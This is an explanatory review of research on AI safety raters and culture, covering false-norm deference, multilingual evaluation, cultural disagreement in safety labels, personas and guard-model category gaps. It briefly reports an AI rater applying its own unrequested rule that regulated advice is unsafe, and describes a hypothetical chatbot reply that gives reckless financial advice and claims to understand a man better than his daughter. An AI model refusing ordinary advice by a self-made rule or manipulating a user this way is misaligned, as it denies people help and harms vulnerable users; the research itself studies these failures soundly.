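The drop was 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58 for Grok 4.20, though their scores on the direct questions were similar. The longer requests differed from the direct questions in more than one way, so distraction may not explain the whole drop. Still, the models often missed something they could recognise when asked directly. The tests had models answer users, but an AI rater reading a long response faces much the same problem. Writing a norm into the prompt informs the rater of the custom and directs its attention to the relevant part of the response.

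Giving an AI rater a documented norm helps it judge only the custom that norm describes. *JuICE* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 210 responses against a documented norm for each. The 98 responses that passed contained an average of 6.1 validated errors, compared with 8.6 in those that failed. One response that passed said that Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Gemini accepted this as an example of the documented norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but Korean annotators recognised no such dessert.

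Checking facts one by one worked even less well. The researchers extracted cultural claims from the responses, compared them with Wikipedia or Google Search results, and treated unsupported claims as errors. The F1 scores were 0.20 and 0.12. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but presented it as a feeling about mourning the dead. Annotators objected to this much narrower use, but the search results supported the definition.

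A written norm can also be wrong. Arif and colleagues told their three models the opposite of the real custom, for example that Indonesians open gifts at once. The share of written answers that fitted the real custom fell to 18, 16 and 43 per cent, lower for each model than when the prompt gave no country or norm. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8 per cent of answers followed the real custom.

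The models still retained the correct information. The researchers took cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country. When the models had access to the false norm, they answered 26 and 18 per cent of these cases correctly. When the researchers blocked their access to the false norm while they answered, the figures rose to 89 and 86 per cent.

Those are fairly small models, and they were giving advice. But if AI raters defer to their instructions in the same way, a single mistaken line in a cultural guide could produce the same wrong label thousands of times. Training the models on examples that corrected false norms reduced the deference. Afterwards, 85 to 93 per cent of their answers fitted the real custom despite a false norm in the prompt. The models also followed true norms less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

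### Local harms and one annotator per country

Cultural errors can affect safety too. In South Korea, many tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit called *jeonse* instead of monthly rent, and fraudsters exploit the system. A safety test translated from English wouldn't include that fraud, so Choi and colleagues built separate tests for ten countries, each in one main language. One part of each test contains prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with harmful acts, including local ones such as *jeonse* fraud. The other part contains ordinary requests with a hidden local sensitivity, like the Turkish one about bread.

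GPT-5.2 rated the responses. To check its ratings, one native speaker from each of seven countries labelled 100 responses to harmful prompts and 50 to culturally sensitive requests. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 82.9 per cent of the labels for harmful prompts (kappa 0.66) and 87.6 per cent of those for culturally sensitive requests (kappa 0.75).

The cultural figure is high partly because the question was narrow. The rater had to decide whether a response showed awareness of a sensitivity that the researchers had put into the request. It is easy to tell a response that warns the user about throwing away bread from one that doesn't, but harder to find faults that nobody planted.

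Only one annotator per country checked GPT-5.2, so there is no measure of agreement between humans to compare it with, and no way to tell its errors from unusual judgements by the annotator. When pairs of annotators rated how sensitive each topic was in their own country while the test was being built, they agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.50). The annotators who checked GPT-5.2 also came from the group that had helped to choose the test items, so they knew the material well but weren't independent of it.

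Agreement in one country could also have been much lower than the pooled figure. France, Indonesia and Türkiye had no human check. A check would have been especially useful in Türkiye, one of the two countries where the tested models recognised the fewest sensitivities.

The researchers also tested two other AI raters on five countries, with similar results. Gemini 3 Flash matched the annotators on 89.0 per cent of cultural labels and 80.3 per cent of harmful-prompt labels, and Qwen3.5 397B matched them on 85.1 and 84.2 per cent. On the harmful prompts, these two raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.84) much more than either agreed with the annotators (0.59 and 0.69). Agreement between AI raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right about local harms.

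Choi and colleagues also flipped some of GPT-5.2's labels at random, at rates based on the disagreements they had observed, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. They acknowledge that this rules out only random errors as a serious problem. A rater that consistently misread one country's customs would make the same mistake for every model it rated on that country.

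### Language and cultural knowledge

An AI rater can fail on a Telugu response because it reads Telugu poorly or because it doesn't know how people live where Telugu is spoken. AI safety institutes and related government offices from several countries encountered both problems together when they tested models in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. One aim of the exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) set out at a summit in Paris, was to compare AI evaluators with human ones.

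The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, describes a multilingual test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them on both models. AI ratings differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

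A shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese is one of the better-represented languages online and Telugu is not. The prompts were translations, so many of the harms in them were probably not specific to one country, and missing local knowledge is a less likely cause than in *JuICE*. The AI raters may have misread tone or indirect wording, or the human experts in some countries may have applied a stricter standard. The models in the exercise are now old, and newer raters may do better.

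AI raters can give middling scores in languages they handle poorly. *JuICE* cites an earlier test of AI raters, MM-Eval, in which this often happened in languages with less training text. That would be a problem for preference labels, because two responses with the same middling score produce a tie or an almost arbitrary choice.

Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the country the same and changing the language. In *JuICE*, AI raters caught more errors in English responses about South Korea and Indonesia than in responses written in Korean and Indonesian. For Indonesia, recall was 7.1 percentage points higher in English for thick errors and 3.2 points higher for other errors. For Bangladesh, it was 4.9 points higher in English for thick errors and about the same for others. Thick errors therefore seem harder to catch in the local language, though the responses in each language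 were different texts with different errors.

The AI raters missed thick errors even in the language and culture that their training data probably covers best. The average F1 of the 14 raters was lowest for American responses in English, at 0.214, and highest for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali, at 0.419. The higher score doesn't mean that the raters understand Bangladesh better than the United States, because the Bengali responses contained many simple language mistakes, which are easier to catch. Most of what people objected to in the American responses was thick.

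The tests by Choi and colleagues show that models can be about equally able in two languages but know much less about one of the cultures. On a general knowledge exam, the ten leading models scored almost the same in Korean (84.4 per cent) and Hindi (84.9 per cent). Yet they detected 59.8 per cent of the hidden sensitivities in the South Korean requests and only 37.7 per cent in the Indian ones. The Indian requests may have been harder, but weaker Hindi is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

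The researchers also gave models the requests for seven countries in both English and the local language. On average, the models noticed almost exactly the same share of sensitivities in each (47.5 per cent). They did slightly better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, and in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. The researchers suggest this is because much of the detailed writing about customs outside Europe is in English. That explanation is tentative, since the differences were at most about 6 percentage points.

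Models that specialise in the local language haven't solved the problem either. On Korean responses in *JuICE*, EXAONE 4.5 33B, a South Korean model, had an F1 of 0.235. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 0.396, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.481. Regional models for Indonesia also did worse than the strongest general ones. A developer who needs an AI rater for Korean therefore has to test the candidates against Korean readers, because training in a language is a poor guide to how well a model will judge the culture.

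## Whose standards an AI rater applies when cultures disagree

Local readers can usually agree that a story about Dhaka or Seoul has got something wrong, but other disputes can't be settled that way. One online comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with broadly secular values found it offensive, but all five raters from countries with more traditional values did. An AI rater that calls the comment safe agrees with the first group, and no further fact about the comment would show which label is correct. For such items, it is more useful to know whose judgments the AI rater's labels resemble.

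### Whether culture predicts safety ratings

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured how often cultural groups disagree about safety. They first looked for datasets that recorded both where raters came from and basic demographic details such as age and gender. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified. These covered chatbot conversations, AI-generated images, hate speech and offensive comments. None had balanced its raters on all four of culture, age, gender and ethnicity. For most safety datasets, then, nobody can check whether the human labels reflect the standards of one part of the world, even when those labels serve as the reference for an AI rater.

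The researchers grouped the raters using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. The map places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar values and histories form cultural zones, which don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

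A difference between two zones' ratings could have other causes. One zone's raters might be younger, or a few unusually strict people might have rated many items. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to each dataset, in which a rating is the sum of several parts:

rating = overall average + severity of the item + strictness of the individual rater + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + error

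They then tested whether including the cultural zone improved the model's fit, and it did in six of the eight datasets. One of the two exceptions had drawn 97 per cent of its raters from a single zone, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

Adding the zone had a small effect, reducing the unexplained differences between individual raters by an average of 4.6 per cent across the eight datasets. The largest reduction was 18.5 per cent, in a dataset about stereotypes in generated images. Most of the variation in raters' strictness therefore occurs within zones. In D3, the largest dataset, the zone also changed how age and gender affected ratings. Only D3 had balanced age and gender within each zone, so such an effect may have been undetectable in the other datasets.

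### Measuring culturally sensitive items

A culturally sensitive item is one that raters from exactly one of several cultural groups would judge unsafe. If a dataset has no raters from that group, its labels will mark the item as safe. To count such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four groups by combining secular or traditional values with survival or self-expression values. They counted a group's ratings of an item only if at least three members had rated it and, in most cases, those members weren't all of the same age group, gender or ethnicity.

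For each group q, the researchers estimated H(q), the probability that most people in the group would call the item unsafe. The sensitivity score for that group is

S(q) = H(q) × the product of (1 − H(r)) over every other group r

S is the probability that group q would call an item unsafe while all the other groups would call it safe, assuming the groups' verdicts are independent. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one group.

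Suppose five people from each group rate a chatbot's answer.

| Group | "Unsafe" votes | H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.89 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 0.34 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.11 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.02 |

H is less extreme than a simple majority verdict because five people are a small sample. Even when four of the five call the answer unsafe, there is about one chance in nine that most of group A would consider it safe. Group A's score is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.89 × 0.98, or about 0.51, so the answer narrowly counts as culturally sensitive. In a pooled vote, 13 of the 20 raters would have called it safe, and the result would not have shown group A's objection.

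If one more person in group B had objected, S for group A would have fallen below 0.3 and the answer would no longer count, because two groups would then probably consider it unsafe. The measure counts only answers that a single group objects to, so it misses cultural disagreements where the groups split two against two or where only one group accepts the answer.

Six datasets had ratings of the same items from more than one group. In four of them, between 10.9 and 13.9 per cent of the items were culturally sensitive. The rate was 3.0 per cent in a fifth dataset, about the severity of harmful topics. The sixth had only nine usable items, one of them sensitive. The average across the six was 10.5 per cent. Requiring S to be above 0.7 lowered the average to 3.4 per cent, and raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered it to 0.4 per cent.

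Part of that fall comes from the number of raters, not from how strongly the groups disagreed. With four groups of three raters each, the sharpest possible split is three "unsafe" votes in one group and none in the others. That gives an S of only 0.77, so no such item could pass a threshold of 0.8. The lower rates therefore don't show that deep disagreements are rare. The 10 per cent figure, on the other hand, may overstate disagreement, because on most multi-point scales the researchers counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe. That suits a search for missed harms, but it counts even a mild reservation as an "unsafe" vote.

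Raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries made a disproportionate share of the objections. In the three largest sets of sensitive items that included these raters, they were the group that objected to 481 of the 738 items. One of those sets came from DICES-990, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India, in which 107 of the 130 sensitive items were unsafe only to this group. Raters in these countries may see harms that others overlook, or they may use the "completely safe" option less readily. Either way, a dataset without them would label most of these items safe, and an AI rater that did the same would be scored as correct.

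### Predicting each group's verdict

If AI models could predict how each group would vote, developers wouldn't need to recruit raters from every group. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could do this. They trained two, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on part of the human ratings. They gave the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of the value scales and asked them to answer as raters from each group would.

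The researchers compared the models with a rule that always answers "unsafe". This rule is harder to beat than it sounds, because the F1 score doesn't count correct "safe" verdicts. If half the items are unsafe, the rule has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and on CREHate, a hate speech dataset. They didn't consistently beat it on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups. On D3, every model did about as well as the rule, or worse, at predicting ratings from the secular, survival-oriented group and the traditional, self-expression group. These two groups had the fewest training items (807 and 1,629, compared with more than 2,800 for each of the others). A shortage of training data can't explain the poor results of the two prompted models, which weren't trained on these ratings.

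The prompt may be part of the explanation. It asked for the views of people with, for example, "Secular, Survival" values, a group that contains both Confucian societies and Orthodox Europe. Even a well-informed person might struggle to say how such a group would rate a comment. A prompt that named a country could have worked better, but the study didn't include one.

All four models were also small. DeBERTa-Large has 435 million parameters and Gemma 3 4B has about four billion, while the two commercial models were cheaper versions run at a low reasoning setting. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't replace the judgement of people from different cultural groups. Their results support this for models of that size, but don't show whether the largest current models would do better.

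Models did somewhat better at the less ambitious task of flagging items on which groups are likely to disagree than at predicting each group's verdict. People from several cultures can then rate the flagged items first. The experiment combined the 485 culturally sensitive items in D3 with 485 that every group had called safe. After training on most of these items, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 on the rest and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging everything would have scored 0.67, since half the test items were sensitive, so the improvement was modest. It was statistically significant for Gemma (p = 0.044) but not for DeBERTa (p = 0.071). Both models did clearly better at separating items that every group called safe from items that every group called unsafe.

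In practice, sensitive items would be much rarer than in this test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are sensitive and 900 are clearly safe. If Gemma's precision and recall in the test were both 0.72, it would flag 72 of the sensitive items and about 250 of the safe ones. About 22% of the flagged items would be sensitive, compared with 10% of a random sample. Having people rate the flagged items would make good use of a limited budget, but it would miss 28 sensitive items.

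The flagging models also need suitable training data. Models trained on D3 didn't learn to find sensitive items in CREHate or DICES-990, and training on all three datasets together didn't clearly help. Models trained only to recognise items that everyone considers unsafe didn't learn to find sensitive ones either. A developer would therefore have to collect ratings from several cultural groups on its own kind of content before a model could help choose which items to send those groups next.

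### American and Chinese raters on the same images

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, tested much larger models on questions of taste and appropriateness instead of safety. They generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, in matching pairs of American and mainland Chinese scenes, such as a celebratory meal in each country. Each image came with a question that raters answered on a scale from 1 to 5. A typical source of disagreement is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals.

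Five American and five Chinese raters scored every image. Raters within each group agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture each image depicted, so the disagreement wasn't about what the images showed.

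The correlation was negative mostly because each pool preferred its own country's images. The Americans rated American images 2.2 points higher than Chinese ones on average, while the Chinese raters rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within a single kind of image, such as Chinese food, the two pools' ratings had a weak positive correlation, between 0.04 and 0.39, so the pools didn't have opposite tastes.

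Six AI raters scored the same images: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from the United States, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from China. The table gives their average distance from each human pool, in points on the five-point scale.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

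Overall, the AI ratings were closer to those of the Chinese pool, mainly because the AI raters seldom gave low scores. Depending on the model, only 6 to 16 per cent of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 images that the American pool rated 2 or less on average, only 10 to 24 per cent of the AI ratings were that low. A rater that gives nearly everything a 3 or more will be close to whichever pool liked the image. In this collection, that was usually the Chinese pool, because the Americans gave many Chinese images very low scores.

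By the same mechanism, the AI raters would have looked American if the Chinese raters had been the harsher pool. Lee, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the tilt depends on which pool is more permissive. In a check with 60 real photographs, the AI ratings were closer to the American pool's on American photographs and to the Chinese pool's on Chinese ones, which also fits this explanation.

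The researchers argue that leniency explains only part of the AI raters' tilt toward the Chinese pool on Chinese images. When they got the AI raters to use low scores a little more often, the AI ratings of those images stayed closer to the Chinese pool's. This is some evidence for their view, but most of the missing low scores were still missing, so leniency could explain more of the remaining tilt than they allow.

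A model's country of origin made little difference to whose ratings it matched. On Chinese images, both the American and the Chinese models were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones (1.00 against 1.74 points for the American models, and 0.88 against 1.92 for the Chinese models). After accounting for the image and the prompt, origin changed the gap between these two distances by about 0.1 points, and the effect disappeared when the researchers measured agreement by correlation instead of distance. Choosing a Chinese model would do little to make the labels match Chinese raters, at least on questions like these.

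These results come from a narrow test. All ten human raters were between 24 and 30, knew both cultures, and had responded to notices in university-linked social media groups. Older people or people who knew only one of the cultures might have disagreed more. The researchers also designed the questions to divide the two pools and discarded those that everyone would answer alike, so the correlation of −0.12 doesn't estimate how often Americans and Chinese people generally disagree. They used generated images to keep lighting and composition the same within each pair. The photographs reproduced the main pattern, but the tilt towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images was 0.18 points, compared with 0.44 for the matching generated images.

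### Personas and example ratings as remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the AI rater whose view to take. Lee, Sharma and colleagues tried this with personas, instructing the rater to answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person would. Some personas also included an age range and the social media the person used. The researchers gave each persona in both English and Chinese.

Personas helped somewhat. When the persona matched the culture in the image, the AI raters' average distance from that culture's raters was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it didn't match. The hardest case was predicting how Americans would rate Chinese images. Even with an American persona, five of the six models, all but Llama 4 Scout, stayed closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones on these images. The extra detail about age and social media made almost no difference, and the same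 was true of the language of the prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best in that hardest case. With an American persona, its ratings were 1.26 points from the American pool's. When the human raters were judging images from their own country, the closest AI ratings were 0.59 points from the American pool's and 0.68 from the Chinese pool's. The two human pools were 2.16 points apart on Chinese images, so an AI rater with an American persona was a poor substitute for American raters, but a better one than Chinese raters would have been.

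A persona identifies a group but doesn't show how its members use the scale. Lee, Sharma and colleagues therefore also showed each AI rater five other images with the scores that one of the pools had given them, one example for each score from 1 to 5. These examples should have helped if the AI raters had merely been unsure when to give a 1 or a 2.

Adding example ratings tilted the AI raters' scores for Chinese images further toward the Chinese pool. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese pool's rating and +1 is the American pool's, the average AI rating moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, while low scores became no more common. The examples had nearly the same effect regardless of whose ratings they showed, so even American examples moved the AI raters further from the American pool. Adding examples to an American persona also cancelled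 much of the persona's effect, moving the average from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37.

The study doesn't establish why this happened. Perhaps the model couldn't tell from five scores alone what a group cared about, so it had no rule to apply to the next image. More examples, or examples with reasons, might work better.

### Whether AI raters are Western

Earlier research described AI models as closest to Western raters. In the best-known example, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), volunteers from 87 countries rated 600 short texts online. Half described everyday behaviour, which the volunteers rated for social acceptability, and half were possible hate speech. The researchers compared each demographic group's average ratings with existing datasets and models, including GPT-4, and concluded that both matched Western, white, college-educated and younger people best.

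The figures for GPT-4 are less one-sided than that summary. Its ratings of social acceptability had a correlation of 0.74 with those of people from English-speaking countries, and the same correlation with those of people from the Confucian zone. The correlation was 0.71 for the Baltic countries, 0.67 for Protestant Europe, 0.59 for West and South Asia, and 0.47 for both Latin America and the African-Islamic zone.

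Unequal group sizes complicate the comparison. People from English-speaking countries provided 8,289 ratings, or about 28 for each of the 300 situations. The Confucian zone provided 528, fewer than two per situation, and Latin America provided 281, about one per situation. An average of 28 ratings is much more stable than a single rating, so it will usually correlate better with any reasonable set of ratings. Some of GPT-4's apparent distance from Latin Americans could therefore be noise. The Confucian zone result is more striking for the same reason, because GPT-4 matched that zone's rough average as well as it matched the very stable average for English-speaking countries.

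Studies of groups defined by race and gender also have mixed results. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used the DICES-350 chatbot conversations, which 112 people from ten such groups had rated for safety. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. According to *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), which summarises several such studies, this study found no clear alignment with any demographic group. But an earlier study in the same summary, on offensiveness and politeness, found that models' ratings were closest to those of white people and women.

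More recent models can still match a pool of raters overall but fail to match one group within it. When Omar and colleagues applied their replacement test to DICES-350, four models passed against the pooled raters, but only one passed in every demographic group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter test for studies that aim to preserve differences between people. It rejects an AI rater that makes the labels less consistent, but also one that makes them much more consistent, because extra consistency can hide real variation among raters.

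An overall safety label can also hide what people disagree about. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), the raters of DICES-350 answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and safety policy violations, and the overall label combines their answers. One group may object to a conversation because it is biased and another because it takes a political side. An AI rater could match both groups' overall labels for reasons neither group would accept.

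AI raters don't always apply Western standards. In *Jury Duty*, three American models gave Chinese images ratings closer to those of Chinese people than to those of Americans, and in *NLPositionality*, GPT-4 matched English-speaking and Confucian raters equally well. The older findings that AI raters are Western still have some value, though, because other groups matched less well and group size may explain only part of the gap.

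In *Jury Duty*, each pool's strictness explains the results better than its origin. A lenient AI rater will tend to match permissive groups, wherever they live. If AI raters were equally lenient about safety, they would miss many of the objections that, in Saakyan and colleagues' data, came only from traditional, survival-oriented countries. Nobody has tested this directly, and AI raters aren't always lenient. They were stricter than people when they checked advice against written customs, and much stricter than experts when they checked research plans. An AI rater's standards can therefore be close to one group's on one task and another group's on a different task.

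Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting an AI rater's agreement with each human pool separately. On their images, even the best match between an AI rater and a human pool was weak (a kappa of 0.27), but the two human pools had a kappa below zero with each other. If researchers used agreement between the pools as the human ceiling, this AI rater would seem to exceed it by matching one pool, without representing both.

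### Imitating individual people

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He and colleagues had AI raters imitate particular people instead of groups. Their annotators could prefer either response or stay neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The best all-round set-up gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of a person's earlier judgements and their spoken reasons for them. The model then correctly predicted 58.1 per cent of choices on harmlessness and 55.8 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 48.2 and 50.0 per cent without examples.

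The examples did carry information about the individual. When the researchers replaced a person's own judgements with someone else's, average accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Reasons also helped more than choices alone. In *Jury Duty*, by contrast, example scores without reasons either didn't help or did harm, but the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

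The gains were still small. Averaged over the set-ups, the models did not significantly outperform a rule that ignored the responses and always guessed each person's most frequent answer.

The cases most relevant to cultural disagreement are those in which someone departs from the majority. Annotators did so on 20 per cent of the harmlessness pairs and 23 per cent of the helpfulness pairs, and the models correctly predicted their choices on these pairs 37 and 36 per cent of the time, respectively. A system that always predicted the majority answer would get none of them right, as He and colleagues point out. But picking one of the three options at random would be right a third of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance.

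The models also did worse at imitating annotators who often disagreed with the others, whose views a majority vote already leaves out. The researchers didn't compare cultures, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. They also didn't ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again later, so there is no way to tell how well even a perfect imitation could have predicted their judgments.

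### Countries as proxies for cultures

Studies that sort raters into cultural zones infer each person's culture from a country. But a country contains many regions, religions and classes, and someone who moved abroad last year may not share their new neighbours' values. *Jury Duty* avoided this inference by recruiting people who identified with the culture, spoke its language and regularly used the country's social media. Saakyan and colleagues treat their reliance on cultural zones as their study's main limitation. They add that the Inglehart-Welzel map reduces culture to two dimensions and may encourage fixed ideas about nations or stigmatise developing countries. The World Values Survey doesn't cover every country, and the researchers dropped raters born in places such as Cuba, Sri Lanka and Sudan when they assigned zones.

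In their data, how well culture predicted ratings depended on the proxy used for it. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, zones based on a rater's country of birth predicted safety ratings better than zones based on country of residence. In DIVE, a set of generated images, country of birth predicted ratings but nationality didn't. The size of the groups also mattered. Zones predicted ratings in PRISM, but the four broader groups that the researchers used to define culturally sensitive items didn't.

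Other studies that Saakyan and colleagues review found that a person's moral values or rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Asking every rater about their values would remove the need to group raters by country, but it takes more time and money and raises privacy concerns. Where that information is missing, the researchers recommend using the rater's country of birth or longest residence.

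The finding that culture affects safety ratings still holds despite this objection. Sorting raters by country improved predictions in six datasets, which wouldn't have happened if country had nothing to do with values. Putting people into the wrong cultural group usually makes the groups look more alike, so the true differences may be larger than the measured ones.

Using a poor proxy for culture, such as nationality, is a more serious problem when an AI imitates raters than when a developer recruits people. A developer who recruits 20 raters in India still gets 20 separate judgements and can see how much those people disagree. An AI rater told to answer as a typical Indian has to give one opinion for the whole country.

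## Harm categories the AI rater has not been taught

An AI rater whose standards match its users' can still pass a harmful response if it hasn't been taught that this kind of content is harmful. Safety policies list the harms their writers thought of, and training examples usually cover only some of those.

### Three reasons a harm can be unfamiliar

Suppose a retired man tells a chatbot that he has argued with his daughter about his savings. The chatbot recommends putting all the money into one property fund, says he doesn't need a financial adviser, and tells him that it understands him better than his daughter does.

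An AI rater might label a reply that recommends putting all one's savings into a single fund as safe, because the rater's written policy doesn't cover that kind of harm. If the policy covers only violence, hate speech, harassment and sexual content, the rater will find no match. The model may well have learned from its training text that the advice is reckless, but its instructions don't cover reckless financial advice.

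A policy might forbid unqualified financial advice while the rater's training examples include none. If every unsafe example was violent or abusive, the rater will have learned to recognise threats, insults and talk of weapons. Calm advice about property funds looks much more like the safe examples, so the rater may answer "safe".

The last sentence of the reply illustrates a harm that few people had recognised until recently. If no policy covers chatbots that present themselves as a substitute for family, nobody will have written a rule or labelled examples for it. Human raters who follow the same policy will probably pass the sentence too, so the mistake won't show up in the agreement rate.

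In a pairwise comparison, the AI rater could even choose the reply to the retired man over a drier answer that suggests seeing an adviser, because the reply sounds warmer and more confident.

### One reply under three category lists

The verdict of a guard model, which is trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, can depend heavily on its list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium. That list includes specialised advice on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Google's ShieldGemma has four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

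Llama Guard 3 can therefore classify the investment advice as unsafe under one of its categories. ShieldGemma has no category that clearly fits the advice, and WildGuard would have to classify it as misinformation. None of the lists has a category that obviously covers the remark about the daughter.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared these three guard models on the same answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five language models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia documents to draw on. The table gives, for some of the subjects, the share of answers that each guard model flagged as unsafe.

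| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Explosives | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers about fraud, which none of its four policies mentions. General leniency can't explain this, because it flagged more answers about explosives and chemical weapons than Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard did. The gap on fraud is not visible in the overall flagging rates, which were between 14 and 20 per cent for all three models. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. The comparison had no human safety labels, so it can't show which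 model was right.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guard models flagged it. On fraud, this in effect required both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to flag the answer, because ShieldGemma nearly always labelled answers safe. The majority rule flagged 13.0 per cent of the fraud answers, fewer than either Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard flagged alone. Combining raters helps with an unfamiliar harm only if most of them have learned to recognise it.

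The benchmark also leaves out specialised advice, on the grounds that the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. That may be sensible for a benchmark, but it means raters can do well on it without ever judging a reply like the one about the property fund.

### Six AI raters on advice and automated decisions

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of request that such benchmarks omit. The study started with 89 requests from an existing safety benchmark. Fifty asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire an applicant. The other 39 concerned more obvious harms, including violence, self-harm and crime, which the study groups as "violence". Adding versions with different names, places and currencies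 brought the totals to 300 advice and decision requests and 56 "violence" requests.

Six AI raters labelled each request as safe, unsafe or "dual use", meaning that it could serve both good and bad purposes.

| AI rater | Violence requests called safe | Advice and decision requests called safe | Advice and decision requests called dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 45% | 25% |
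| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 73% | 14% |
| Command A | 0% | 75% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 81% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 13% | 59% |

Every rater called fewer than 10 per cent of the violence requests safe, but for advice and decisions the share ranged from 13 to 81 per cent, partly because some raters used the middle label more readily than others. The share labelled neither safe nor middle, and so presumably unsafe, still ranged from about 1 per cent for Command A to 29 per cent for Gemini. Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested for comparison, did worse than the general-purpose models on the obvious harms, calling 28.6 per cent of the violence requests safe.

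GPT-4o mini then answered the requests, and the six raters judged, yes or no, whether each answer refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues in the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers about advice and decisions unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, a rule the other raters didn't apply. On these answers, the six raters' alpha for "safe" was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, even though they gave the same verdict about three-quarters of the time. For the violence requests, alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu.

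The raters could interpret the instructions differently, because a question such as "Is the response safe?" doesn't define "safe". The models apply similar definitions to violence. On financial advice, one model may have learned that the subject should be avoided, another that it needs a disclaimer, and a third that it is ordinary help. People given the same question might disagree in much the same way.

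The researchers also tested whether each rater's verdicts stayed consistent across languages. They machine-translated every request and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then compared each rater's verdicts on the original and all five translations. Cultural sensitivity was the least stable criterion overall. Gemma's alpha with itself was 0.20 on advice and decisions and 0.02 on violence. On closer reading, the researchers found that Gemini sometimes judged answers on whether they mentioned the user's culture and sometimes on whether they avoided stereotypes.

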